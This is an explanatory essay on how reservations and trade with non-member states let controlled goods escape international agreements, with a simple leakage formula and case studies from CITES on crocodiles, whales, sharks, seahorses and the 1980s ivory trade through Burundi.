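# Reservations and trade with non-members in international agreements on controlled goods

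## What a reservation is, and how controlled goods leak through non-members

A controlled-goods agreement is an international arrangement, binding or not, under which states ban or license trade in listed goods. These goods include elephant ivory, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nuclear equipment and, more recently, the advanced computer chips used to train AI systems. Some of these agreements are treaties that almost every country has joined, while others are informal groups of exporting countries with no treaty.

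Most international agreements on controlled goods have two gaps. A member may be able to exempt itself from a rule it dislikes, usually through a declaration called a reservation. And some states never join, so members have to settle what they may sell to those states and buy from them. For the item concerned, a member with a reservation is often in much the same position as a non-member. How much harm either gap does depends on economics as well as law, since it matters whether anyone outside the rules can make the goods, pass them on or use them.

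### The law of reservations

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general law on reservations. Article 2 defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing, ratifying or otherwise joining a treaty, and that "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" for that state. A statement with that aim is a reservation even if the state calls it a declaration or an understanding.

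Exclusions that a state declares after joining a treaty are harder to classify. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, adopted *Reservations to Treaties*, a set of non-binding guidelines that it called a "toolbox". Under these guidelines, a state that has already joined a treaty may add a reservation only if the treaty provides for it or no other party opposes it. Yet lists of controlled goods can grow for decades after a treaty begins, and a treaty may let its parties opt out of new entries. In earlier commentary, the Commission (2000) held that exclusions declared after joining are "certainly not reservations" but "partial denunciations", closer to leaving part of the treaty than to joining on conditions. Its examples, though, were mostly of states ending duties they already had, as under a labour convention that lets a party drop whole parts after ten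 years. A state that opts out of a new listing does so before the duty begins. The word "reservation" commonly covers that case too, as it does in CITES (1973), the convention on trade in endangered wildlife, which treats a reserving party as a non-party for trade in the species concerned.

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or permits only specified reservations that do not include it. Where the treaty is silent, the reservation must not be incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". That phrase is vague, and the 2011 guidelines clarify it only slightly. Under them, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. A reservation for the only good that a treaty controls would fail this test almost by definition, but one for a single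 entry in a list of thousands would be hard to challenge, even if that entry accounts for most of the trade's value.

Other states have only limited power to block a reservation. Parisi and Ševčenko write in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention* that before the First World War, a reservation needed the consent of every party. Article 20 of the Vienna Convention keeps that requirement only for treaties among a limited number of states where each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole text. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises doesn't need other states' acceptance. In most other cases, the reserving state becomes a party once one other state accepts the reservation, and a state that doesn't object within twelve months counts as having accepted it.

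Suppose a treaty bans trade in a certain hide, and state A joins with a reservation to the ban. State B accepts the reservation and state C objects. Under Article 21, the reservation modifies the ban between A and B for both states: A may sell to B and, on a literal reading, B may buy from A. Between B and C the ban stands as before. Between A and C the ban does not apply "to the extent of the reservation", so C's objection has nearly the same effect on the hide trade as acceptance would. C can take the stronger step of refusing to have the treaty in force with A at all, but then A has no obligations to C under the rest of the treaty either.

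These default rules work badly for a trade ban, which is a reason for drafters to write their own, as in CITES. If B must treat A as a non-party for the hide, B may buy it from A only as the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties allow. If B has a matching reservation, the two can trade the hide with each other outside the treaty's rules. A side agreement between A and B could produce the same result, but Article 41 forbids such agreements where they would harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. That test does not apply to two separate reservations made under a clause that authorises them.

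The rules for states that never joined are simpler. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a non-party, without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. A treaty rule can also come to bind all states as custom, but for a list of goods this is slow and uncertain. The parties to a controlled-goods treaty therefore cannot order an outsider to stop producing, buying or reselling. A clause on trade with non-parties binds only the parties, and it works through what they refuse to sell to outsiders or buy from them.

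None of this applies to informal regimes, because the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements under international law. Members of informal regimes have no reservations in the legal sense, and they may not need them where the regime lets each member decide whether to license exports of goods on the common list.

### Exceptions, grandfathering and withdrawal

Several other devices let goods through, and they differ from a reservation mainly in who controls them. An exception is a permission that the group or its governing body grants to a member or a transaction. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer likewise puts reservations among the tools that a state uses alone and exceptions among those that need a collective decision. The group can refuse an exception, attach conditions to it or let it lapse. A valid reservation lasts until the state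 that made it withdraws it, which Article 22 allows at any time without anyone else's consent.

Grandfathering exempts goods or contracts that predate a rule. Some of this protection is automatic, because under Article 28 a treaty does not normally bind a party for acts that took place before the treaty came into force for that party. But selling old stock after that date is a new act, so exempting those sales requires a separate clause. Grandfathering usually covers all parties equally, and it should shrink as the old stock runs down, provided officials can tell old goods from new ones.

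Withdrawal ends a state's membership and all its duties under the treaty. Helfer cites a study of 142 randomly chosen treaties, 60 percent of which had an exit clause. The most common clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and the large majority don't require reasons. But under Article 44 a state may withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. A government that objects to one listing out of hundreds, and has no right to enter a reservation, must put up with the listing, break the rule or leave.

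### Do reservations widen a treaty or hollow it out?

The case for reservations starts from that hard choice. Helfer compares flexible clauses to insurance policies, because a government that is unsure how a treaty will affect it is readier to sign if it can limit the damage later. More states join, negotiators can write more demanding obligations, and a state under pressure can adjust its commitment instead of violating it. Edward Swaine, another legal scholar, went further in an article quoted by the international law blog Opinio Juris in *Swaine on Treaty Reservations* (2006). He argued that reservations also benefit states that make none, because those states can easily learn from each reservation at least one point on which the other state cannot meet the original terms. To show the drawback of strictness, he cited the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court.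 It prohibits reservations, and he thought this contributed to the United States' decision to stay out. He allowed that the American case may be exceptional, and that the effect is probably strongest in states that divide the power to ratify between branches of government.

Helfer also gives the counterargument that if a clause is too easy to use, governments will use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. States that would prefer to cooperate can anticipate this and put less money and effort into compliance themselves, so the damage spreads well beyond the state that took the exemption.

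Most of the empirical work concerns human rights treaties. *Avoiding Obligation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that governments use reservations to escape obligations that would have consequences, and that the likelihood of enforcement by domestic courts is one of the two main factors. Neumayer, in *Qualified Ratification*, examined six core human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies attach more reservations and similar statements than other countries do. States with a better reputation for respecting rights may reserve more because they expect their courts to apply the treaty, so they read the text closely and exclude what they cannot deliver, while governments that expect no enforcement sign everything. If so, ratification without reservations is weak evidence of commitment. Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, adds that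 human rights agreements contain more reservations than other agreements, but that the difference disappears after controls for the underlying cooperation problem and the number of parties.

Much of the disagreement about reservations arises because people compare the reserving state with different alternatives. If the state would otherwise have stayed outside the treaty, nothing is lost on the reserved item and the treaty gains the state's compliance on everything else, but if it would otherwise have joined in full, the reservation is pure loss. Nobody observes what the state would otherwise have done, and a government that wants an exemption has good reason to exaggerate its readiness to stay out. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency that has always refused reservations to its conventions, offers a partial test. It told the International Law Commission that it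 had turned away ratifications with reservations from Poland, India and Cuba in the 1920s, Peru in 1936 and Belize in 1989, and that each state either dropped its reservation or could not ratify. So some threats to stay out are bluffs, but not all. The organisation did not say how often each outcome occurred, and its record cannot include governments that never tried to ratify.

A treaty can also fall between a free right to reserve and a complete ban. Swaine pointed to the Convention on Cybercrime, which allows reservations to some provisions but not others. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues from observed state behaviour that the way a treaty frames its options strongly affects what states do with them, in ways that a model of purely rational governments would not predict. A treaty that binds a state to each new listing unless it opts out may therefore produce quite different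 results from one that binds it only if it opts in, even though both give the same freedom on paper.

Evidence from human rights treaties applies only partly to controlled goods. When one state reserves on a human rights duty, the other parties can still perform theirs as before, but a state that reserves on a traded good becomes a lawful seller or buyer, and traders everywhere can respond. The harm from the exemption then depends on how much business moves to that state, and the same is true of non-parties.

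### Three channels of leakage

Leakage is restricted trade, production or use that continues or grows outside the reach of an agreement because of its gaps. The leakage rate is the increase outside the agreement divided by the reduction inside it. If the rate is zero, the agreement has reduced the activity by as much as it appears to have, whereas a rate of 100 percent means the activity has only moved somewhere else.

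The most familiar channel is production in non-member states. When members make less of a good, it becomes scarcer and more expensive, and producers in non-member states expand to fill part of the gap. Capacity limits this expansion. A farmer can breed more animals within a few seasons, but a country without the machinery and engineers for a difficult industrial product may need decades.

A non-member that produces none of a controlled good can still be the main route through which it leaks, because moving goods through a country takes only a port and a willing trading company. In diversion, a member lawfully exports to a buyer in a non-member state, who resells the goods to a user or destination that the agreement forbids. Goods can also enter members' markets from outside under papers that hide their origin. If members' direct sales to a forbidden destination fall by 100 units and resales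 through a non-member rise by 40, the leakage rate is 40 percent.

In use outside, the goods can stay lawfully in a non-member state while the activity that the agreement was meant to prevent takes place there. A company can even use computer chips from another country by renting them over a network, which is known as remote access. Border checks don't detect this because only data crosses the border.

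A party with a reservation can play any of these roles for the item it reserved. A ban on buying from non-parties deprives producers there of customers, while a ban on selling to non-parties hinders the passage of goods through those countries and their use there.

### How large the leak is: a formula for production outside

A short calculation gives the size of the leak from production outside the agreement. Let *Q* be world output of the good and *s* the share that outsiders produce. When the price rises by one percent, outsiders' output rises by *e* percent (their supply elasticity) and world consumption falls by *d* percent (the size of the demand elasticity).

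Members now cut their output by a small amount *c*, and the price rises by a small fraction *g*. Outsiders produce *s·Q·e·g* more than before. Buyers consume *Q·d·g* less. Supply must equal demand again at the new price, so these two responses together have to make up the whole cut:

c = s·Q·e·g + Q·d·g

The leakage rate L is the outsiders' extra output divided by the cut. Q and *g* appear in every term and cancel:

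L = s·e / (s·e + d)

If world output is 1,000 units and outsiders make a fifth of it (*s* = 0.2), with *e* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.6, the formula gives a rate of 0.3 / 0.9, or 33 percent. When members cut 10 units, the price rises by about 1.1 percent, outsiders add 3.3 units and consumption falls by 6.7. If outsiders make only a fiftieth of world output (*s* = 0.02) and nothing else changes, the rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 5 percent. Getting the main producers to join can therefore matter far more than the number of members.

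The other two terms deserve as much attention as the share. Where buyers have no good substitute and *d* is 0.2, leakage in the first example rises from 33 to 60 percent. Time works through *e*. In the first year, before anyone can build a new factory, *e* might be 0.3 and the leakage 9 percent; after a decade of investment *e* might be 5 and the leakage over 60 percent. An early evaluation of an agreement can thus look much better than a late one with no change in anyone's compliance. (All these values are illustrations and not estimates for any particular good.)

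The formula assumes that members' remaining output does not respond to the price, as under a firm quota. If some members can produce more as the price rises, their extra output offsets part of the cut. The formula also assumes a single world market with one price. If members refuse to buy from outsiders, the outsiders lose those customers, the price they face rises less, and they have less reason to expand production. The refusal may also give them an incentive to join.

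The formula also holds only for small cuts. As members cut production, outsiders' share of the remaining output grows, and so does the leakage from each further unit cut. If members in the first example stop producing entirely and both elasticities stay constant, total leakage is about 54 percent instead of 33. If outsiders start with a fiftieth of production, it is about 31 percent instead of 5, but only if they can expand their output to about sixteen times its starting level. High barriers to entry would prevent such growth, at least for many years. Where barriers are low, even a small group of non-members could undermine a ban much more than the 5 percent figure suggests.

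A ban on imports works in the opposite direction. When members stop buying, the world price falls and non-members consume more of the good. Leakage therefore depends on non-members' share of world demand and on how strongly they respond to a lower price.

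## Reservations to wildlife listings: crocodiles, whales and sharks

The record of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) since it entered into force in 1975 shows how states use a right to opt out of single listings. CITES has 185 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025). Because so few states remain outside, a government unhappy with a listing will usually consider a reservation before it considers leaving.

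The treaty covers more than 40,900 species, mostly plants, and sorts them into three appendices. Appendix I holds species threatened with extinction. Trade in these requires permits from both the exporting and the importing country and must not be for "primarily commercial purposes". Appendix II, by far the largest, holds species that could become threatened if trade went unregulated. Commercial trade in these is allowed, but the exporting country must first issue a permit. It may do so only after its scientific authority has made a "non-detriment finding", a judgement that the export will not harm the species' survival. Appendix III holds species that a single country has listed to get other countries' help in enforcing its wildlife law.

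The parties to CITES meet every two or three years and can add a species to Appendix I or II, or move it from one to the other, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A government that loses the vote is bound by the change unless it enters a reservation within 90 days of the meeting, as Article XV(3) allows. A party may enter a reservation to an Appendix III listing at any time under Article XVI(2), and a state may enter one for any listed species when it joins under Article XXIII. CITES doesn't allow general reservations, so a government has to name the species.

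According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026), a change to Appendix I or II also takes effect 90 days after the meeting unless the parties agree to delay it. The period for entering a reservation therefore normally ends when the listing takes effect. A party that does nothing has accepted the listing, and if it later wants a reservation, it would have to leave the treaty and rejoin with one.

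The drafters probably included the reservation clauses to attract more members, and one early commentator expected public opinion to keep their use rare. In the law review article *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*, Sands and Bedecarré (1990) found that states had used the clauses freely. By 1987 Japan alone had entered 14 reservations on Appendix I species.

### Which trade a reservation frees

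A reserving party is treated as a non-party for the species, but its exemption is incomplete because every other party keeps its own duties. The table below draws mainly on a United States regulation, eCFR's *What happens if a country enters a reservation for a species*. An "ordinary party" here is one without a reservation on the species.

| Seller and buyer | Papers for the shipment |
|---|---|
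| Two ordinary parties | Appendix I: export and import permits, and no primarily commercial trade. Appendix II: an export permit |
| An ordinary party and a reserving party | A valid CITES document naming the appendix that lists the species |
| An ordinary party and a non-party | Comparable documents from the non-party's authorities |
| Two parties with matching reservations | None, unless the goods pass through an ordinary party |
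| A reserving party and a non-party | None, unless the goods pass through an ordinary party |

A reservation therefore frees trade only with another reserving state or a non-party. An exporter whose customers are all ordinary parties gains almost nothing from one. It gains even less for Appendix I species, because in 1981 the parties banned all commercial trade in them between reserving and non-reserving parties, as Sands and Bedecarré note. Under the transit rule, a cargo travelling between two reserving states also needs papers if it passes through an ordinary party's port.

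A reservation can be more useful to a country with a deep-sea fishing fleet than to other countries. CITES treats landing animals caught in waters outside any state's jurisdiction as a form of trade, called "introduction from the sea". Only one state is involved, so no foreign government can demand a permit. If that state has a reservation on the species, its vessels can land a high-seas catch for domestic sale without any of the treaty's checks.

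### Crocodiles: an exemption from both sets of rules

In 1979 France entered reservations when the parties moved most populations of the saltwater crocodile from Appendix II to Appendix I, and announced that its trade in these animals would fall outside the treaty. France had followed the Appendix II rules for these crocodiles before the move, and it went on applying them to a less endangered population that stayed in Appendix II. French traders therefore needed permits for skins from the less endangered population, but could buy skins from the more endangered ones without any CITES papers if the seller was in a non-party or another reserving state. Sands and Bedecarré repeat the wildlife law writer Simon Lyster's verdict that this was "absurd".

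The French position depended on how to interpret a species' move from Appendix II to Appendix I. If the move only tightens the existing listing, a reservation to it should leave the Appendix II rules in place. But if the move deletes the species from Appendix II and lists it anew in Appendix I, the deletion ends the Appendix II duties and the reservation removes the Appendix I duties as well.

The parties responded in 1983 by adopting a resolution, now CITES's *Conf. 4.25 (Rev. CoP14) Reservations*. The current version accepts the second reading and tries to remedy its consequences. It recommends that a party with a reservation on an Appendix I species treat that species as if it were in Appendix II "for all purposes, including documentation and control". It also calls on reserving parties to keep trade statistics and report them each year. Neither measure is binding, so a state that ignores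 both keeps its reservation.

Under the same reading, a move also cancels every existing reservation on the species, because it counts as a deletion. This is useful because a reservation would otherwise last until the state chose to withdraw it. A state that wants to stay exempt must enter a new reservation within the time limit, and the resolution instructs the treaty's secretariat to remind such states in time.

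The CITES parties could only recommend that France withdraw its reservations, but the European Economic Community could require it. The Community's regulation implementing CITES required all member states to withdraw all their reservations from 1 January 1984. A uniform rule was also practical, because skins that enter one country in a common market can move on to the others. Uniformity seems to have mattered more than giving up reservations permanently. CITES's official list, *Reservations entered by Parties* (2013), shows that by October 2013 most members of the European Union held the same reservations on subspecies of red fox in Appendix III.

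### Whales: matching reservations, and one that fell short

The same list shows matching reservations by Iceland, Norway and Japan, the three countries best known for commercial whaling. All three had reservations on common minke, Antarctic minke and sperm whales, which are in Appendix I except for the minke whales of West Greenland, which are in Appendix II. For fin whales, Iceland's and Japan's reservations covered the whole species, while Norway's covered only certain populations, including the one off Iceland. The three countries could therefore trade meat from most of these whales with each other as if the whales had never been listed. Of the three, only Japan had a reservation on Bryde's whale, and only Iceland had reservations on blue and humpback whales.

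Iceland's whale reservations all date from April 2000, when it joined the treaty. While Iceland was a non-party, Norway and Japan, which had held reservations since the 1980s, could already trade these species with it without papers. Joining with reservations therefore left that trade as free as before, while Iceland began complying with the treaty on nearly everything else. It is unknown whether Iceland would have joined without the reservations.

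It is hard for outsiders to track how much whale meat is traded under these reservations, because a shipment between two reserving parties needs no CITES permit and the main safeguard is a request that they report statistics. Maron (2019) wrote in *Why Japan stopped some of its controversial whale hunts*, a National Geographic report, that Japan could not sell its coastal minke catch abroad because CITES would ban the sale. The ban applies to sales to parties without reservations, but not to sales to Iceland or Norway.

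Japan's 1981 reservation on the sei whale excludes the North Pacific, where Japan began hunting the species in 2002 under a research programme. By then the 90-day period for entering a reservation had long passed. Every sei whale that the fleet brought in from the high seas was an introduction from the sea of an Appendix I animal, so Japan had to certify that the whale was not for primarily commercial use.

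International Environmental Law Project's *Legality of Japan's Issuance of Introduction from the Sea (IFS) Certificates* (2017), a legal brief from an American law school arguing against Japan, counted 1,453 sei whales taken from 2002 to 2017. At its figure of about 12 tonnes of edible products per whale, the catch would have yielded some 17,000 tonnes. Scientists kept samples and certain body parts, and the crew cut up, packed and froze most of the rest on board for sale. From 2003 to 2011, about 80 percent of the meat went to wholesalers, and most of the remainder was sold at a discount for uses such as school lunches. Japan nevertheless recorded these landings as scientific.

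Japan argued that it killed the whales for research and that meat sales paid for academic work. The brief replied that CITES rules depend on what happens to the specimen after landing, whatever the purpose of the hunt. In October 2018 the Standing Committee, an elected panel that handles compliance, concluded that Japan was mainly selling the meat commercially and told it to stop. If Japan refused, the other parties could stop recognising its export papers for all listed species. By early 2019 Japan had ended its high-seas sei whale hunt and said it would issue no more certificates for the meat.

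Japan moved some of its sei whale hunt closer to shore. CITES does not cover whales that a country catches in its own waters and sells at home. Maron reports that Japan set a coastal quota of 25 sei whales up to July 2020, compared with the 134 a year it had planned to take under its research programme. If Japan filled the quota, the leakage rate was about 19 percent, so coastal catches offset only a small part of the reduction.

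The threat worked because CITES covers so many goods. Japan left the International Whaling Commission, which deals only with whales, at about the same time, but it stayed in CITES, since leaving would have put its legal trade in thousands of other species at risk. Such pressure can also drive a state out, as it did the United Arab Emirates, which withdrew after the parties imposed a total trade ban on it in the mid-1980s and rejoined in 1990. Even with Japan, the process was slow. Peter Sand, the treaty's first secretary-general, considered the outcome a success but pointed out that more than a decade had passed since parties first heard of the problem.

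### Sharks: reservations without buyers

At their Bangkok conference in March 2013, the CITES parties added the oceanic whitetip, the porbeagle, three hammerhead sharks and the manta rays to Appendix II, but delayed the listings by 18 months, to September 2014. Japan and Guyana entered reservations on all five sharks, and Guyana also entered one on the manta rays, according to CITES's *Reservations on Appendices I and II* (2013). Yemen reserved on the hammerheads, and Iceland and Denmark (on behalf of Greenland) reserved on the porbeagle.

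Canada entered reservations to every change the conference had made, from turtles to rosewood, because it needed time to finish its domestic legal procedures. The number of reservations is therefore not a reliable measure of how much trade states want to keep.

None of the large importers of shark products joined Japan in entering reservations. In the UBC News interview *Amanda Vincent on Japan’s rejection of CITES trade regulation for sharks*, Vincent, a marine biologist who had campaigned for the seahorse listing, said that Japan was "essentially on its own". It could export without CITES documents only to non-parties and the few small states that had also entered reservations. Hong Kong alone handles roughly half of the world's shark fin imports, and Japanese fins needed the same documents there as any others.

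China's position partly resulted from the rule on species that move between appendices. It had reservations on the scalloped hammerhead and the porbeagle when they were in Appendix III, and these lapsed when both species moved to Appendix II. To stay exempt, China had to enter new reservations within 90 days, and it did not. Vincent credited growing environmental awareness and a wish for international approval. But it is also easier for a government not to renew a reservation than to withdraw one that its fishing industry values, which fits Galbraith's argument that the framing of treaty options affects what states choose.

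Japan gave up part of its exemption in a declaration attached to its reservations, promising to carry out the treaty's export-permit procedures voluntarily for shipments to all countries, including non-parties. The exemption then mainly left Japan free to land sharks from the high seas and to import them from other exempt states. This freedom made little difference for the oceanic whitetip, because the four main international bodies that manage tuna fishing had already barred their members' vessels from keeping any they caught, with some exemptions.

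### Seahorses: did trade move to a non-party?

A better test of leakage needs trade figures from both inside and outside the treaty, and these are available for seahorses. The parties listed all seahorses in Appendix II in 2002, effective May 2004. Most of the trade is in dried animals for traditional medicine. Hong Kong, where CITES applies, and Taiwan, which is not a party, are both important markets with customs records from before the listing.

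Kuo and Vincent, in *Assessing the changes in international trade of marine fishes under CITES regulations*, used these records to look for a break in the trend. They fitted a line to each series, allowing its level and slope to change in a given year, and tried several years to find the best fit. For Hong Kong, the best-fitting year was 2005, just after the listing took effect. Average imports there fell by about two-thirds, from 21.9 tonnes a year in 1998–2004 to 7.1 tonnes a year in 2005–2014.

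Imports to Taiwan, a non-party, also fell, from an average of 1.3 tonnes a year before the listing took effect to 0.9 tonnes after it, so recorded trade shows no leakage there. This is probably because the treaty binds exporters whatever the destination. Thailand, which supplied about 60 percent of Hong Kong's seahorses and 70 percent of Taiwan's before the listing, is a party and needed a non-detriment finding to export to either. A non-party can buy freely only from an exempt seller. Indonesia was one potential seller because it had a reservation on seahorses, as did Japan, Norway and South Korea, but Kuo and Vincent do not report a surge in exports from Indonesia to Taiwan.

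Several points weaken the conclusion that the listing caused the decline. In Taiwan's data, the best-fitting break came in 2001, before the parties had voted. Wild seahorse numbers may have been falling anyway, and no population series exists to test this. Hong Kong's import prices rose from 2007, which suggests that supply shrank rather than demand, but scarcer seahorses would have raised prices just as stricter permits would.

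Customs records also miss smuggling. The CITES database shows an average of about seven million dried seahorses in trade, but fishing crews accidentally catch at least 37 million a year. Some of the difference is sold domestically or returned to the sea, but surveys in Thailand found considerable illegal trade at the country's borders. By 2016, after national bans and suspensions, 96 percent of the earlier global trade would no longer have been legal. The customs data show that lawful trade did not move to the non-party, but not how much of it continued without permits among the treaty's members.

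### Oceanic whitetips: a gap that reservations do not explain

Market evidence shows trade in oceanic whitetip sharks that permit records miss. The Maldives presented this evidence in a paper for the CITES Standing Committee, *Evidence of continued non-compliant trade in Appendix-II listed shark species (Carcharhinus longimanus)* (2023). Hong Kong's customs service records how much shark fin arrives but not which species it comes from. Traders there trim the fins and sell the scraps cheaply, so geneticists bought random bags of scraps and identified the species from DNA. One study using this method estimated that oceanic whitetips made up 0.3 percent of the trade.

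The Maldives applied this share to Hong Kong's imports for 2015–2017, equivalent to about 43,400 tonnes of wet fins, which gives 130 tonnes of oceanic whitetip fins. Fins are about 5 percent of a shark's weight, so these came from roughly 2,600 tonnes of whole sharks. The trade that countries reported to CITES over the same period, converted in the same way, was 382 tonnes, so the estimated trade through Hong Kong alone was almost seven times the recorded world total.

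The 0.3 percent share could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.6 percent, which would put the total between about 870 and 5,200 tonnes. Even the lowest total is more than twice the recorded trade. The Maldives also treated all recorded fins as dried, which maximizes the recorded trade and so narrows the gap.

Two of the paper's other claims are much weaker. It says that trade continued at about the same level as before the listing, but it applied the same 0.3 percent share to both periods. Its estimate for whitetips therefore had to fall by the same percentage as total fin imports, about 3 percent, whatever happened to the species. The raw share of whitetip scraps dropped from 1.25 percent in 2014 to about 0.2 percent in 2015 and 2016, then rose to 1.6 percent in 2017, but these figures come from as few as four scraps a year, too few to show a trend. The paper's summary also states that up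 to 36,216 sharks passed illegally through Hong Kong. That number is the catch reported to the tuna bodies minus the trade reported to CITES, and some of that catch may never have left the country that landed it.

Reservations can explain only a little of the gap. Only Japan and Guyana had one for this species, and neither recorded commercial exports. Japan had promised to use permits, so lawful Japanese sales to Hong Kong should appear in the records. The paper cannot rule out unrecorded exports from Japan, because it left Japan out of its comparison of catches after the listing. Non-parties may account for another part of the gap. Some of the fleets with the largest catches fly their flags, although the Maldives traced several of these to vessels chartered from parties.

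Seizures suggest that most of the unrecorded trade came from parties that had accepted the listing. Hong Kong confiscated over 5.2 tonnes of oceanic whitetip fins between 2014 and 2021 because the shipments had no CITES permits. The exporting countries included Kenya, Mexico, the Seychelles, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had a reservation on the species. They also included Guyana, which did have a reservation, but its exporters still needed papers in Hong Kong.

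### The reservations after Samarkand

At their conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, the parties moved the oceanic whitetip, the whale shark and all manta and devil rays from Appendix II to Appendix I, effective 5 March 2026. They also added the gulper sharks, a family of deep-water species, to Appendix II from June 2027.

Japan entered reservations on all four groups. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry explained the consequences for traders in *ワシントン条約第20回締約国会議における附属書改正における留保及び決議・決定の採択結果を踏まえた国内制度の改正について* (2026). For the three groups now in Appendix I, Japan applies Appendix II procedures to both exports and imports, as Conf. 4.25 recommends. Its import controls do not cover the gulper sharks.

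This is close to the reverse of what happened with crocodiles. Japan had entered reservations to the Appendix II listings of the oceanic whitetip and the whale shark, so it had no treaty duty to apply the Appendix II rules to either. The move to Appendix I cancelled those reservations. Japan's new reservations exempt it from the Appendix I rules, but because it follows the recommendation, it now applies Appendix II procedures to imports as well as exports. On paper, its controls on these two species are tighter than those it promised in 2013, which covered only exports of the sharks listed that year.

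Such permits will not reopen the main markets, because parties without a reservation may not trade commercially in Appendix I species with a party that has one. Japan can lawfully trade these sharks and rays commercially only with non-parties and any states that have matching reservations.

The conference had set a zero export quota for wedgefishes and giant guitarfishes, two groups of rays in Appendix II. Indonesia entered a 24-month reservation to the quota so that it could complete its domestic preparations, according to the treaty's depositary in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Réserves à l'égard des amendements à l'Annexe II par l'Indonésie* (2026). After 5 December 2027, the reservation counts as withdrawn without any further decision by Indonesia.

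## Ivory: trade through non-parties before and after the 1989 ban

Much of the ivory trade of the 1980s ran through countries outside CITES, unlike the recorded seahorse trade. Poachers killed elephants in member countries, smugglers carried the tusks into a neighbouring non-member, and dealers there sold them to buyers in Asia.

Commercial trade in tusks was still legal at the time. Ghana had placed the African elephant in Appendix III in 1976, and the parties added it to Appendix II a year later. A shipment therefore needed a permit from the country where the elephant had lived.

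### How poached tusks became lawful cargo

Burundi had practically no elephants, yet it traded hundreds of tonnes of raw ivory a year. Sudan banned raw ivory exports at the end of 1983, and Belgium joined CITES in January 1984, which tightened controls across Europe. According to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987), these two changes pushed much of the trade towards Burundi.

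Most of the tusks came from parties to the treaty. When the treaty's secretariat analysed a large stock held in Burundi, it traced 40 percent to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), 30 percent to Tanzania and 20 percent to Zambia. Smugglers brought at least some of the tusks in by road. In June 1986 Zambian officials found 564 tusks in a hidden compartment of a truck bound for Burundi.

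Burundi's government licensed ivory traders and did not require importers to show papers from the country of origin, so a tusk that had left Tanzania illegally was a legal import in Burundi. As a non-party, Burundi had no duty to ask about the tusk's earlier history.

Dealers then shipped the ivory to Japan, often through Singapore, Macau or the United Arab Emirates. This route through a non-party depended on Japan, which was a party but until 1985 let ivory in on a certificate of origin and very rarely checked whether the certificate was valid. Hong Kong applied the treaty more strictly and gradually lost its African suppliers, so it turned to Japan. In 1984 Hong Kong imported 260 tonnes of whole tusks, two-thirds of which came through Japan.

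In April 1985 Japan began to require a valid export permit from the country of origin. Its imports fell from 474 tonnes in 1984 to about 305 in 1985 and 79 in 1986. Over those two years it imported some 560 tonnes less than it would have at the 1984 rate. But in about 18 months, traders stockpiled 400 to 500 tonnes in Burundi, Singapore, Macau and the Emirates. This suggests that much of the ivory Japan no longer imported was stockpiled instead, though the comparison is rough because some of Japan's imports had always gone on to Hong Kong.

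### The amnesty of 1986

The parties agreed on a quota system at their Buenos Aires meeting in April 1985. Each African state with elephants would set its own annual export quota and mark every tusk with a unique number. Importing states would accept raw ivory only from countries that followed the procedures. A non-party could take part if it promised in writing to comply.

If existing stocks stayed outside the system, dealers could go on buying poached tusks for years and pass them off as old ones. The parties therefore gave owners one chance to register their stocks, with a deadline of 1 December 1986. Owners could then export registered ivory with CITES papers without having to show where it came from.

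Twelve states and territories registered 118,884 tusks:

| Holder | Tusks | Tonnes | Average tusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 55,819 | 270.5 | 4.8 kg |
| Hong Kong | 28,477 | 178.5 | 6.3 kg |
| Burundi | 17,848 | 89.5 | 5.0 kg |
| Djibouti | 1,997 | not given | not given |
| Eight others | 14,743 | 115.3 | 7.8 kg |

The CITES report gives the same tonnage for Burundi throughout, but an annex by the trade analyst John Caldwell lists 18,148 tusks instead of 17,848. The annex also includes Burundi in its total weight but not in its total number of tusks, so dividing the weight by the number gives an average of 6.6 kilograms per tusk instead of 5.6. Singapore's 270 tonnes include only whole tusks. Singapore and Macau also held almost 47 tonnes of cut pieces.

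Caldwell also plotted how many tusks fell into each weight class. The curves for Burundi and Singapore were almost identical, both peaking at about 3 kilograms, as one would expect if most of Singapore's ivory had come through Burundi. The many small tusks are consistent with poachers killing whole elephant families instead of choosing large males.

The secretariat acknowledged that all of Burundi's registered ivory and most of Singapore's had left the countries of origin illegally. It argued that it had to accept the stocks anyway, because neither Burundi nor Singapore had broken its own law and the parties had not made legal origin a condition. Most delegates had known that some of the ivory would be illegal, but not how much there was.

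The amnesty had some success in getting states to join CITES or follow its rules. Singapore deposited its papers to join the treaty on 30 November 1986, one day before the deadline. Burundi promised to follow the ivory rules, and Macau passed a law to apply CITES.

The owners of the stocks gained more from the registration. Caldwell reported that ivory with legitimate papers sold for several times the price of ivory without them, and Sands and Bedecarré repeat a press report that the registered stocks quadrupled in price. Between the Buenos Aires decision and the deadline, dealers also had about 19 months to buy more tusks or move them to a better place. Macau registered only 22 tonnes, although a CITES official had seen several times that amount there earlier in 1986. Its authorities thought much of the rest had gone to Singapore or to local carvers. At least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared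 stock had recently arrived from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai.

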